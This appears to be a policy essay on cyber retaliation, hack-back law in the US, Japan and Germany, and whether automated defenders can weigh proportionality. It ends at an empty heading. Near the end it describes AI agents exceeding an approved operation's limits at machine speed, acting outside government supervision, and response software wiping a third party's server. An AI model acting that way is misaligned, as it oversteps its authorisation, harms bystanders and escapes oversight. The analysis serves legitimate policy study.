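In November 2014 hackers wiped thousands of computers at Sony Pictures and published employees' emails, salaries and unreleased films. The studio was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about killing North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un. That June, North Korea had called the film an act of war. The United States regarded it as lawful speech, and so did not recognize the harm North Korea claimed.

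In December 2014, the FBI blamed North Korea for the attack on Sony Pictures. North Korea denied carrying out the attack but praised it. President Barack Obama called it "cyber vandalism" rather than an act of war, and promised that the United States would respond proportionally, at a time and place of its choosing. Sony put the cost of investigation and repair at about $35 million for the financial year. That figure leaves out the embarrassment and the threats that led cinemas to drop *The Interview*.

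North Korea's internet connection failed for more than nine hours on December 22 and 23. North Korea blamed the United States, which did not confirm any involvement. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House homeland security committee, later described the outage as retaliation. But the country had so few connections to the outside world that a small group of amateurs could have caused the outage.

In its acknowledged response to the Sony hack, the United States imposed sanctions on three North Korean organizations and ten people on January 2, 2015. Officials did not claim that the ten had taken part in the hack. No one published a calculation showing why the sanctions were proportional, and it is hard to see how anyone could have made one. North Korea did not visibly escalate against Sony, but its hackers continued operating. In 2018, US prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer over the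 Sony attack, the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, and the WannaCry ransomware outbreak of 2017.

### A drone, a canceled air strike and a database

On June 20, 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone worth more than $100 million. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, and the United States said it was over international waters. President Donald Trump approved air strikes and then called them off. He wrote that a general had told him 150 people could die, and that this was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone".

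American newspapers, citing unnamed officials, reported that Cyber Command, the US military's hacking force, attacked computers of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) that day in place of the canceled strike. The New York Times later reported, also from unnamed officials, that the operation had wiped a database the Guards used to plan attacks on oil tankers. The canceled strike is on the record, but the Pentagon did not confirm either report about the cyber attack, and Iran's telecommunications minister said that no American cyber attack had succeeded.

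The 2019 US cyber operation against Iran is the clearest case of a leader using a cyber operation as a milder substitute for bombs. Trump mainly weighed human lives against a drone, and most people can rank those without a formula. Ranking a database against a drone would have been much harder. Iran saw shooting down the drone as its answer to an intrusion, so the two governments disagreed about whose turn it was to respond.

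The wider conflict continued. Iran seized a British-flagged tanker in July. In September drones and missiles hit Saudi oil facilities, and the United States blamed Iran, which denied it. Reuters reported that the United States then carried out another cyber operation, this time against Iran's ability to spread propaganda. The June operation may have prevented something worse, but there is not enough public evidence to tell.

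### Israel's water and Iran's port

The real exchange closest to the invented port case began in April 2020, when hackers entered systems that controlled Israeli water facilities. A Western intelligence official told the Financial Times that they had aimed to raise the level of chlorine in household water. According to Ynet's *Iran suspected in cyberattack on US water systems* (2026), Israeli and Western officials said the attackers had routed their activity through American and European servers to hide its origin. The Western official thought abnormal chemical readings could have shut down the pumps and left thousands of people without running water in a heat wave.

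None of that harm occurred, so a defender that returned the harm it had suffered would have done almost no harm in return, while one that returned the harm it thought the attackers had intended might have tried to poison a city. Any automated system would need a rule for such near misses, and a small change in that rule would produce a very different response.

On May 9 computers that managed ships, trucks and cargo failed at Shahid Rajaee, a large Iranian port on the Strait of Hormuz. Traffic backed up on the roads and at sea. The Washington Post reported that Israel appeared to have caused the failure, apparently in response to the water attack. Iran's ports authority said that the attackers had failed to enter its own systems and had damaged only some private operators' computers. Israel has never officially claimed the operation. If the press account is right, Israel answered a cyberattack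 with another cyberattack on a different service.

Two more attacks on Israeli water pumps came to light that summer. Faulkner's *Cyber-attacks against Israel's water infrastructure* reports that Israel's water authority described the targets as small agricultural installations that local people repaired at once, with no damage to service. The sequence from water to port to water looks like a chain of replies with no increase in harm only if the rest of the conflict is left out. In July an explosion wrecked a centrifuge workshop at Natanz, and The New York Times cited an intelligence official who said that Israel had planted a bomb. Either side may have seen the bomb or the port attack as part of a much longer conflict.

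### NotPetya and Albania

Unlike most cyber attacks, NotPetya, which spread on June 27, 2017, hit many victims that were not its intended targets. Its makers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and from there it copied itself through company networks around the world, scrambling data beyond recovery. The Danish shipping company Maersk put its losses at up to $300 million and had to reinstall thousands of servers. A White House estimate put the worldwide total at about $10 billion. Russian companies, including the state oil company Rosneft, also reported attacks.

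The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military for the NotPetya attack in February 2018, and the United States imposed sanctions in March. Russia denied responsibility. The harm counted worldwide was far greater than whatever the planners expected in Ukraine, so m, the ratio of the receiver's count of harm to the sender's, may have been very large.

Stuxnet also spread beyond its target. The security company Symantec had found about 100,000 infected machines by September 2010, roughly 60% of them in Iran. But Stuxnet did damage only where it found a particular setup of industrial equipment, so nearly all those machines suffered little harm. In both cases people chose to release the program and software then controlled where it spread, but only Stuxnet's designers had limited the damage to a specific kind of target.

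Albania's response to a 2022 cyberattack shows how a victim can respond firmly without hacking anyone. On July 15, the attack forced the government to close its online services, on which much of the country's public administration relied. Albania shelters several thousand members of the Mujahedin-e Khalq (MEK), an exiled Iranian opposition group, and the hackers' messages criticized the government for hosting them. The FBI later found that the attackers had gained access about 14 months before the attack.

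On September 7 Albania officially blamed Iran, broke off diplomatic relations and gave the embassy staff 24 hours to leave. Prime Minister Edi Rama later said he had considered invoking NATO's mutual defense clause and decided against it. Iran denied the attack. The United States, after its own investigation, put sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry. Within days hackers hit Albania's border control system, and US agencies judged that this was probably retaliation for the public attribution.

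Microsoft's investigators concluded that the July attack was retaliation for earlier cyber attacks on Iran that the Iranian government blamed on Israel and the MEK. If so, Albania was attacked for something that neither its government nor its hackers had done. The Albanian government considered the attack on its public services unprovoked, while Iran, on Microsoft's reading, saw it as getting even.

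### Iranian finance in June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, 2025. Four days later a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow claimed to have destroyed data at Bank Sepah, which it accused of financing Iran's military. Customers reported trouble accessing their money. The next day the group attacked Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Companies that trace cryptocurrency payments found that the group had destroyed about $90 million rather than stealing it, by moving it to addresses for which almost certainly nobody holds the keys.

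News organizations have long linked Predatory Sparrow to Israel, but Israel has not acknowledged the connection. The group described its targets as tools of the regime and of sanctions evasion. To people with savings on Nobitex, the attack was a loss of private property, although the company promised to cover the loss.

No one has identified an Iranian cyber reply that clearly answered these two attacks, and both sides were already firing missiles. Iran's most consequential response was to cut most of the country off from the global internet. A government spokeswoman cited the attacks on the bank and the exchange as reasons. This defensive shutdown probably took away far more user-hours of service from Iranians than the attacks had. A ceasefire took effect on June 24.

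### American water systems in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The American Bazaar reported that Dan Caine, the chair of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Cyber Command was among the "first movers". Cyber operations were therefore part of the war from the start, and there was no peaceful period to measure a reply against.

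*Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory by the FBI and five other US agencies, is the best official evidence of what followed. It attributes attacks since March on programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves, to a group affiliated with Iran. The agencies described the harm as disruption and, for some victims, financial loss. They judged that Iranian campaigns had escalated "likely in response to hostilities", which is an inference about motive. The advisory also lists internet addresses that the attackers had used since January 2025, more than a year before the war.

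The Free Press Journal reported that US strikes on June 10 damaged two reservoirs in the Iranian port town of Sirik and left about 20,000 people without safe drinking water in temperatures of 45 to 50°C. Iran's foreign ministry called this a "calculated war crime". Within two days Handala, which presents itself as an activist group but which researchers link to Iran's intelligence ministry, claimed to have broken into Californian water utilities in reply. It said it had chosen not to interrupt the supply, and cited Stuxnet among its grievances.

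Handala answered an attack on water with an intrusion into water systems, a reply that was similar in kind but vastly smaller. The victim, California Water Service, described an even smaller effect, saying it saw no sign of disruption, according to SecurityWeek's *Cal Water Investigating Iranian Hackers' Claims*. SJV Water's *Iranian-linked hacking group did not breach CalWater billing system, company says* (2026) reports that the company also denied any breach of its billing systems. *Cal Water Confirms User Credentials Exploited in Hacking* (Alger, 2026) reports that it later confirmed hackers had exploited user credentials. Handala had strong reasons to exaggerate the breach, while the company had strong reasons to play it down.

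On July 26 and 27, hackers targeted controllers at more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, and other states soon reported similar incidents. According to CISA, the hackers locked operators out by changing passwords and disconnected equipment by changing its network address, which led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) also lists flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. The FBI first counted seven affected states. A week later, sources told CBS News that at least 12 were affected, and in late August CISA said that attackers had targeted more than 100 exposed systems during July (SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026)).

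The event was less severe for most residents than these totals suggest. In Braham, a Minnesota city of about 1,700 people, a pump stopped and the city drew on stored water, but workers restored the flow by hand within a couple of hours, according to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*. The city still held its annual Pie Day a few days later. Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, told NPR that he could not recall so many targets having their operations disrupted at once. The episode looks minor in hours lost per town but serious as a sign of what an attacker could do next.

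US intelligence agencies thought Iran was likely responsible for the cyberattacks on water systems but had not reached a definite conclusion, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. News From The States relayed press accounts that this early judgment rested on the methods used and the lack of a ransom demand. Officials told The New York Times that someone might have posed as Iranian hackers to raise tension, though experts thought this unlikely (Fox 9's *Cyberattack targets 30+ water systems in Minnesota*). Trump said he did not believe Iran was behind the attack, and he blamed Minnesota. Sherman and Jacobson (2026), in *Trump blames Minnesota for water systems cyber attack*, pointed out that blaming Minnesota would not explain the incidents in other states.

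Even the claim of responsibility is uncertain. NPR reported in mid-August that neither Iran nor CyberAv3ngers, a group that the US government ties to the IRGC, had taken credit. But *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, by Nikita Shah of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that CyberAv3ngers claimed the attacks, calling them a warning and retaliation for strikes on Iranian infrastructure and on Minab, a city in southern Iran. The group may have made this claim after NPR's report. It also tends to exaggerate, so its statement is better evidence of the message it wanted to send than of its motive.

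The Washington Examiner's *Officials say Iran was likely behind cyberattack targeting Minnesota water systems* (2026) called the attacks an escalation in Iran's retaliation. Shah sees them as opportunistic. She argues that the hackers exploited default passwords and equipment left open to the internet, and that Iran's leadership is so fragmented that middle-ranking operators may have acted without orders. Some may even have wanted to sabotage negotiations. Shah's reading seems to me the more careful one, but it makes choosing a response harder, because punishing Tehran for an unauthorized attack could give the people behind it what they wanted.

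The US response is no easier to trace. Trump had been about to resume major strikes on Iran but paused them for talks on the Strait of Hormuz (WaterISAC's *Situation Report* (2026)), so the water attacks did not visibly trigger a military response. On August 24 the Treasury announced sanctions on nearly 60 people, companies and ships, including five alleged hackers. The National Interest's *Iran’s Cyber Retaliation Strategy* (2026) describes the sanctions as partly a response to the sabotage of water systems. The official statement, reproduced in Iran Watch's *U.S. Implements Operation Economic Outcast Sanctioning Iran’s Military Activities* (2026), mentions cyber intrusions into American infrastructure. But CyberScoop reported that the Treasury linked the five to Iran's intelligence ministry, while the main suspect in the water attacks is a group tied to the IRGC. Shah expected the United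 States to strike back covertly, and no such operation has become public.

### Why sequence is weak evidence of retaliation

The table sets out how long each suspected reply took and who connects it to the earlier event.

| Earlier event | Suspected or declared reply | Gap | Who makes the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | Attacks on US banks, from September 2012 | About two years | NSA analysts, in a leaked briefing |
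| Attack on Iran's oil industry, April 2012 | Wiping of Aramco's computers | Four months | Outsiders |
| Attack on Sony, November 2014 | US sanctions | 39 days | US government |
| Loss of US drone, June 2019 | US cyber operation | Same day | Unnamed officials |
| Attack on Israeli water, April 2020 | Disruption of Iranian port | About two weeks | Unnamed officials |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | US sanctions | Almost nine months | US government |
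| Attack on Albania, July 2022 | Break in diplomatic relations | 54 days | Albanian government |
| Strikes on Sirik, June 2026 | Intrusion at Californian utility | Two days | The hackers |
| Attacks on US water, July 2026 | US sanctions | Four weeks | Mostly outsiders |

Governments openly name the attack they are responding to when they impose sanctions or break off diplomatic relations. The link between a retaliatory cyber operation and the original attack comes instead from leaks, anonymous officials or the hackers themselves. This fits the legal record, in which no state has publicly justified a cyber operation as a countermeasure.

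Timing alone is weak evidence of retaliation when attacks are frequent. Suppose, for illustration, that a state's hackers carry out an average of one notable attack a month, at random times and regardless of what anyone does to them. The chance of at least one attack is about 37% in the two weeks after a provocation and 63% in the month after. An observer looking for a reply would often mistake an unrelated attack for one.

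Preparation makes it even harder to tell what an attack responds to. The attackers had been inside Albania's networks for more than a year, and some of the addresses in the 2026 advisory were in use long before the war. A provocation may explain why someone used existing access on a particular day, but not why they wanted that access. An automated defender that logged the attack as a reply to its own last move would fail to account for the earlier preparation, and one that logged it as unprovoked might overlook the provocation.

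### Room to stop

Wherever the record shows how a response came about, people made the decision, and most of these decisions took weeks or months. The exception is June 2019, when the cyber operation came within hours, but a president had just weighed the deaths that an air strike would cause. Delay gave officials time to check who was responsible. Covert action let the other side leave a response unanswered without looking weak, and sanctions or expulsions let a victim respond without breaking anything.

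Victims also tended to play down the damage in public. Ahmadinejad said it was to a limited number of centrifuges, Iran's ports authority said it was to private computers, and Trump denied that Iran had attacked at all. Shah suggests that Trump may have wanted to keep room for negotiations. Each understatement reduces the harm a government feels obliged to retaliate for, whatever its engineers privately think, and corresponds to a smaller m in the arithmetic of getting even. An automated defender that reads the true repair cost from its own logs can't understate the harm in this way unless someone designs it to.

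An immediate automatic counterstrike to the July attacks could have hit the wrong target. In the spring campaign, Iranian-affiliated hackers had worked from leased third-party servers, and the FBI and its partners advised organizations to vet the listed addresses before even blocking them. If the July attackers did the same, software that struck back at the source would have hit a hosting company within seconds, weeks before investigators could say who had rented the server.

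These cases do not show that slower replies prevent escalation, because there is no comparison group and the countries kept fighting by other means. None of the cases has reliable figures on both sides over a long enough period to estimate a response factor.

The published cases are also a selected sample. An exchange becomes known because it was too large to hide, someone leaked it, or a government or hacking group wanted credit or sympathy. Attacks that the victim ignored rarely make the news, which makes states look more vengeful than they are. Covert replies that the target never noticed or never admitted are also missing, which makes states look more restrained, and nobody knows which omission is larger. Iran is on one side of most of these exchanges, usually facing a much stronger opponent, so these cases are least useful for predicting what two evenly matched states would do.

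## Who may strike back

Officials chose nearly all the replies in the exchanges between states, and they could ask a foreign ministry what consequences a strike might have. A company that hacks back has no such adviser. It knows its own losses well, but it usually can't see who else depends on the server it is about to enter. If the government of the country where the server is located takes offense, someone other than the company will have to deal with it.

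Suppose a private company owned the port. In the invented figures, the eight-hour outage costs $2 million, or $250,000 an hour, and wiping the server in B does $300,000 of damage there. If the wipe got the port running an hour sooner, the company would gain $250,000 and pay for little more than an engineer's time. The two countries together would be $50,000 worse off, even before counting the silenced broadcaster and whatever B does next. So a company can be honest, careful and right about its own losses and still respond disproportionately. Governments are biased too, since their scales mostly cover domestic harm, but a government at least has to deal with B afterwards.

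### What American companies may do alone

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorization or to damage one by sending it code. Aspen Digital, the technology program of the Aspen Institute, applies the act to eight tactics. A company may set its files to encrypt themselves when a thief takes them, because that affects only its own data. A booby trap, a stolen file that wipes the thief's computer, is probably illegal, though the company could argue that the thief took the code and nobody sent it commands afterwards. That argument matters for automated defense because a booby trap is about the simplest program that strikes back without human supervision.

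Good motives are unlikely to make striking back legal, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that a person's purpose does not decide whether access was authorized.

### The case for hack-back

Supporters of letting companies strike back point to the shortage of police. *Missed the Marque* (Hardy, 2026) summarizes Tom Uren's point that the FBI can pursue only the highest-priority groups, while the NSA and Cyber Command have other work. Kello, in *Private Sector Cyberweapons*, calls this a "sovereignty gap" and argues that companies need active defenses as well as passive ones because the state cannot protect them against every relevant threat. But the shortage is also a reason for companies to help the police, which they already do through the courts. In 2013, Microsoft and the FBI used a civil seizure warrant to disrupt about 1,400 botnets built with Citadel,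 a malware kit that criminals had used to steal more than $500 million. In 2025, under another court order, Microsoft seized 338 websites belonging to a service that stole passwords. A judge reviews such a plan before anyone acts, though often after hearing only the company's side.

The second argument is speed. In CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, Nikita Shah and Emily Harding write that it can take months of intelligence work to establish whether a gang has links to a state, and the chance to act may have passed by then. This argument has some force, since a criminal who rents a server for a week will be gone before a month-long review ends, but it supports a quick review rather than no review. The urgent task is stopping the intrusion, which a victim can normally do on its own network.

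Hack-back might also deter attackers, who may decide that an attack isn't worth the risk of losing their servers or being identified. But wiping a hijacked machine does the attacker almost no harm. A threat of exposure is more credible than a threat of damage, and it requires less intrusion.

A more pragmatic argument for licensing is that some companies already strike back. The Carnegie Endowment's *Private Sector Cyber Defense* (2017) described a growing global gray market in assertive and even aggressive measures, which a licensing system might bring into the open. Licensing could also enlarge that market, and nobody has good figures on its current size.

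### The case against it

Misidentification is the most obvious danger, since the nearest machine in an attack's trail usually belongs to someone other than the attacker. Supporters reply that some companies can trace attackers better than the police can. Shah and Harding credit the largest companies with intelligence close to a state's, but a port or a hospital has nothing comparable. Even correctly identifying the attacker doesn't reveal who else is using the same server.

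One answer to third-party harm is to make the company pay for it. If the port's owner had to cover the $300,000 of damage in B, the wipe would no longer be profitable. But a shopkeeper in B would have to find out who wiped the server and then sue abroad over a few days' missed sales, which few would do. Liability would therefore make the company take into account only large, well-documented losses.

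Retaliation may also fall on people who had no say in the decision to strike back. Senator Ron Wyden, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Hack Back*, warned that more government hacking would "invite retaliation" against rural hospitals, local governments and companies with no chance against state hackers. In *Private Sector Hackers*, the law firm Steptoe raises a similar concern that operations against criminals could escalate the campaigns that hostile states run with them. Companies also fear for their own staff, particularly if the targets include drug cartels. Criminals already attack hospitals without provocation, which is the usual reply to these concerns, but that doesn't show that provoking them would make no difference.

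### Three private campaigns

Companies and individuals have tried several versions of this, and third parties paid for much of it.

In August 2003 the Blaster worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, began spreading through a flaw in Windows. A week later an unknown author released Welchia, a worm that broke in through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's repair and restarted the computer. It was programmed to delete itself in 2004. Nobody approved any particular intrusion, so this was automated counter-intrusion, and apparently well meant. But Welchia sent out so much traffic searching for new machines that it clogged networks. It disrupted check-in at Air Canada, slowed the intranet of the US Navy and Marine Corps, and in September shut down for several hours the State Department's system for checking visa applicants. Its author may have counted the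 harm as less than zero, since each machine ended up safer.

Blue Security, an Israeli company, had an explicit rule of proportion. For each junk email that one of its half a million or so members received, a program called Blue Frog sent one complaint to the advertised website. Hundreds of thousands of complaints could overwhelm a site, though a single one is hardly an attack. The company said that six of the ten biggest spammers had agreed to leave its members alone. In May 2006 another spammer flooded Blue Security's website with traffic. When the company redirected its web address to its blog, the flood knocked out TypePad and LiveJournal, blogging services that hosted millions of other people's blogs. Blue Security shut down within about two weeks. Its chief executive, Eran Reshef, told The Washington Post that the company had no authority to start a full-scale cyber war.

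Microsoft had a court's permission in 2014 and still harmed bystanders. No-IP let customers attach a fixed web name to a home computer with a changing address, and criminals used some of those names to control malware. A federal judge in Nevada, who had not heard from No-IP, let Microsoft take over 23 of its domains. Microsoft meant to block about 18,000 names and pass all other traffic through, but its servers could not handle the traffic. No-IP said that about four million names stopped working. Microsoft returned the domains within days and later accepted that No-IP had not knowingly been involved in the malware.

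In the three cases, the people acting could not foresee the harm to outsiders, even with a judge involved. The cases don't show that private action always fails, though. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, reported that the No-IP seizure also disrupted about a quarter of the advanced hacking groups it was tracking.

### Attempts to draw a line

*Into the Gray Zone* sought a middle position. The co-chairs of its panel included Dennis Blair, a former director of national intelligence, and Michael Chertoff, a former homeland security secretary. The panel wanted companies to be free to use decoys and beacons, but to take riskier steps, such as botnet takedowns, only in close cooperation with government. It did not endorse breaking into an attacker's systems to disable them. According to Weber (2016), in *Ex-government officials back plan to 'certify' companies for active defense*, the panel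 also recommended that the government certify private organizations for this work, an idea that returned ten years later.

A year after the panel reported, Representatives Tom Graves, a Republican, and Kyrsten Sinema, a Democrat, went further with the Active Cyber Defense Certainty bill. It would have given victims a defense against criminal charges if they entered an attacker's computer to identify him, disrupt an attack in progress or monitor him. They could not destroy other people's data, recklessly cause injury or financial loss, or gain intrusive access to an "intermediary" computer, one that the attacker used but did not own. They would have had to notify the FBI before acting, but the FBI would only have had to acknowledge the notice. Third parties would have kept the right to sue.

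The bill's exclusion of intermediaries matters most in the port's case. If the attacker had hijacked the server in B, the bill would not have protected a defender who entered it. If he had rented it, the answer is less clear, because it depends on whether he owned or primarily controlled the server. The port's defender could not tell whether the server was hijacked or rented, so it would have learned whether it was committing a crime only after breaking in. Graves reintroduced the bill in 2019, but it never became law.

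An American statute could not have protected anyone from prosecution in B. Broeders (2021), reviewing Washington think-tank proposals for private active defense, found that they dealt mainly with the domestic problem and did little to reduce the international one. A company acting for itself cannot justify a hack as a countermeasure, because only states may take countermeasures. If a state instructs or controls the company, the hack generally becomes the state's own act, and the state has to justify it.

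### The memorandum of August 12, 2026

In July 2026 Senator Mike Lee introduced a bill to revive letters of marque, the licenses that once let private ships seize enemy vessels. Under the bill, hackers would have split the profits with the government. Four weeks later, President Donald Trump instead signed *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, a memorandum that treats companies as contractors. It covers "surveillance" operations, which secretly enter systems to collect information, and "effects" operations, which manipulate, disrupt or destroy systems or data. It gives victims no general right to hack back.

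The National Coordination Center, a federal body set up in 2025, runs the program under two executive directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security. An operation has to go through these steps:

1. A US company passes vetting of its technical skill, record, staff and premises, and signs a contract with one of the two departments.
2. It proposes an operation on a standard template, possibly using threat information that other businesses collected in their normal work and shared under a commercial agreement. It has to disclose such agreements.
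3. Officials check the plan against the work of the State Department, the Treasury, the military and the intelligence agencies.
4. The directors review the plan and give the company written approval and direction before it acts.
5. If the company finds that it has exceeded the approved limits, it stops, limits the intrusion on people's data and notifies the center immediately.

The departments may also require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company forfeits if it breaks its contract. They must re-evaluate each company at least once a year.

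The directors cannot approve an operation likely to produce a "Critical Outcome", which means death, serious injury, or effects that amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. If a company comes to believe that an approved operation may have such an outcome, it must notify the center at once, but the published text does not expressly require it to stop.

These limits might not protect the server in B. Wiping it would kill nobody and would probably fall short of force, so directors could approve it. The memorandum does require compliance with international obligations, and the State Department's involvement brings diplomatic consequences into the decision, but nobody represents the server's owner or the 400 firms. The memorandum's examples of mistaken targets are all American people or systems, and a closing clause denies outsiders any right to enforce it against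 the government. A company forfeits its bond only for breach of contract, so it could ruin all 400 firms while staying within its approved limits and forfeit nothing.

The program covers foreign criminal groups that are not "an institutional part" of a government or "wholly operated" under its direction, and it presumes that a group qualifies unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. This wording does not exclude every group associated with a state, though Shah and Harding read it that way. Clarke, Daskal and Kelleher (2026), in *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime*, note that the program can include gangs that receive state support. DiMolfetta (2026), in *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program*, reports that criminal hackers in Russia are hard to separate from the government. Officials could therefore approve an operation against a gang that they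 thought probably worked for Russian intelligence, if they lacked clear proof. Russia would then see American contractors, acting on written American orders, attacking its people.

### Why written approval rules out automatic counter-intrusion

Officials must approve each operation in writing, so the program cannot include software that detects an intrusion and breaks into a foreign server on its own. Two departments must review each plan, which takes longer than 27 seconds. The memorandum does direct the center to use automation to streamline the program, so software could shorten the wait by collecting evidence and filling in the templates.

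It is less clear how much one approval may cover. Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, point out that the memorandum doesn't define the "operations package" that the directors review. Suppose the directors approved a package against all of one ransomware gang's command servers for a month. An AI agent could then choose the servers and disable them one by one with no person approving any particular action, even though the approval was written and the operation specific. The main protection would be the duty to stop, which depends on somebody noticing in time. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *License to Hack* that AI agents make a company more likely to exceed its limits, and that it would do so at machine speed. Cooper and Chertoff add that an agent that exceeds its limits is by definition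 acting outside government supervision, where the company's legal protection would be weakest.

### What remained unsettled in autumn 2026

The legal basis is an exception in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for lawfully authorized activity by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. No court has squarely decided whether the exception protects a company working for those agencies. Cooper and Chertoff note that the memorandum also does not address foreign or state hacking laws, suits by third parties, insurance or pay, and leaves open whether anyone above the directors may approve a Critical Outcome. The Supreme Court recently held in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* that contractors cannot claim immunity for conduct the government did not order or authorize. Hardy doubts that the firms the government wants will accept such risks when the government has offered no apparent payment and has not defined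 the "non-compliance" that would cost them the bond.

The directors' operating procedures were due on October 11. Four days later, the administration was still laying the groundwork and had not resolved payment and protection for companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*). In September the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was still defending the program (Geller, 2026, *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*). By November 19 he was leaving the government after clashes with other officials over AI security (Geller, 2026, *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*). The memorandum names his office as one of two to receive the program's status reports, the first of which is due in February 2027.

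Erica Lonergan, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, asked whether the program was a slippery slope towards private operations against states. The exclusion of state groups is supposed to prevent that, but it is only as reliable as the evidence about which groups belong to a state.

### Japan's independent reviewers and Germany's constitutional problem

In Japan, people outside the agencies that want to strike back decide whether they may. Parliament passed an active cyber defense law in May 2025 that takes effect in stages, with full operation planned for 2027. The law lets the government collect certain data about internet traffic that crosses Japan's borders and lets specially designated police officers enter and neutralize servers used in serious attacks. The prime minister can order the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, to do the same against especially sophisticated foreign attacks. Companies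 supply information but do not carry out these operations.

A new independent commission, whose members are appointed with parliament's consent, has to approve both the data collection and the intrusions. If there is no time to ask, officials may act first and notify the commission afterwards. When the server is abroad, they also have to consult the foreign minister beforehand.

| | Failed US bill | US memorandum | Japan's law |
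|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The victim | Vetted companies, for the government | Police and military |
| Who checks first | The FBI, which only acknowledges a notice | Two officials in the departments running the program | An independent commission |
| Urgent cases | Same notice | No exception in the published text | Act first, then notify |

Japan's reviewers are more independent than the American ones, but Japan's rule for urgent cases is looser. Automated responses would most likely be allowed under an emergency exception, because a defender with seconds to act could always claim it had no time for review.

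Japanese officials have said they could justify entering a foreign server under the doctrine of necessity. Unlike a countermeasure, necessity doesn't require the other state to have done anything wrong, so it suits cases where unknown criminals have hijacked the server. But the act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state. Japan would therefore have to consider what the server does for B, which the American memorandum doesn't expressly require.

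In Germany, the debate has been about whether the federal government may strike back at all. The constitution makes the police of the 16 states mostly responsible for averting danger and reserves the armed forces mainly for defense, so many lawyers think a federal hack-back power would need an amendment. Horst Seehofer, the interior minister until 2021, wanted such a power. The next coalition rejected hack-backs in principle, but its interior minister, Nancy Faeser, soon sought authority to disrupt attackers' servers. Alexander Dobrindt, who took over in 2025, has also pressed for stronger powers.

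German critics warn that a counterattack could hit a hospital whose server an attacker has taken over. They add that hacking back puts everyone at risk even when it hits the right target, because an agency that wants to break into foreign machines at short notice needs unrepaired security flaws and so has a reason to keep them secret. WannaCry and NotPetya both spread using a Windows flaw that the NSA had reportedly known about for years before someone leaked its tools.

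## Whether an automated defender can judge proportionality

The American and Japanese schemes both put officials between an intrusion and a strike abroad. If software replaces those officials, it has to weigh the harm itself. Response software already weighs some losses, but they are almost entirely its owner's.

### How response software chooses

A cost-sensitive response system compares the actions open to it and picks the one with the largest expected damage averted minus the cost of responding. For each action a:

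net gain(a) = p × [D₀ − D(a)] − C(a)

In the formula, p is the probability that the alert is a real attack, D₀ is the damage if the defender does nothing, D(a) is the damage that remains after the action, and C(a) is what the action costs the defender. The table applies the formula to the port with invented numbers. The software estimates an 80% chance that the alert is a real attack, which would cause the $2 million outage if the defender did nothing.

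| Action | Share of outage prevented | Expected damage averted | Cost to the port | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the server in B | 70% | $1,120,000 | $20,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Block it and isolate infected machines | 90% | $1,440,000 | $170,000 | $1,270,000 |
| Block, isolate and wipe the server | 95% | $1,520,000 | $175,000 | $1,345,000 |

The software wipes the server because doing so makes the attacker slightly less likely to return and costs the port only another $5,000. The formula counts only losses to the port, so it omits the $300,000 of damage in B. Uncertainty about whether the attack is real makes little difference either. Once the port has blocked and isolated, the wipe averts a further p × $100,000 for $5,000, so it saves money on average whenever the chance of a real attack exceeds 5%. The formula requires little evidence for actions that are cheap for the defender,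 such as breaking someone else's server.

The obvious repair is another term:

net gain(a) = p × [D₀ − D(a)] − C(a) − w × H(a)

H(a) is the harm to everyone else, and w is the weight the defender gives it. The probability p does not multiply H, because the broadcaster goes off the air whether or not the alert was right. With H at $300,000, the software stops choosing the wipe once w passes 0.25, that is, once the port counts a dollar lost in B as more than 25 cents of its own.

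Someone still has to estimate H. The port's software detects one hostile address, and its builders might enter the price of a rented server, say $2,000. The calculation then favors the wipe even if w is 1. If the builders knew about the 400 firms, they could enter $300,000. The government of B might care mostly about the broadcaster and have no dollar figure for that harm. A builder can include the new term, give foreigners full weight, and still get H wrong by two orders of magnitude because nobody looked up who used the server.

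Even a selfish defender has a reason to find out how B counts harm. If B might answer the wipe by causing another $2 million outage, that risk belongs in C(a), and a 4% chance of it cancels the $75,000 advantage of wiping. But this incentive doesn't protect a shopkeeper whose government is too weak or indifferent to retaliate.

A sum is also a different kind of test from the legal ones. If the outage threatened to cost $200 million, the wipe's extra five percentage points would be worth $8 million, and no plausible weight on the $300,000 would rule out the wipe. Under the law, some obligations can't be traded off this way, and it also matters whether a milder measure would have worked.

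### Rewards, and defenders that explain themselves

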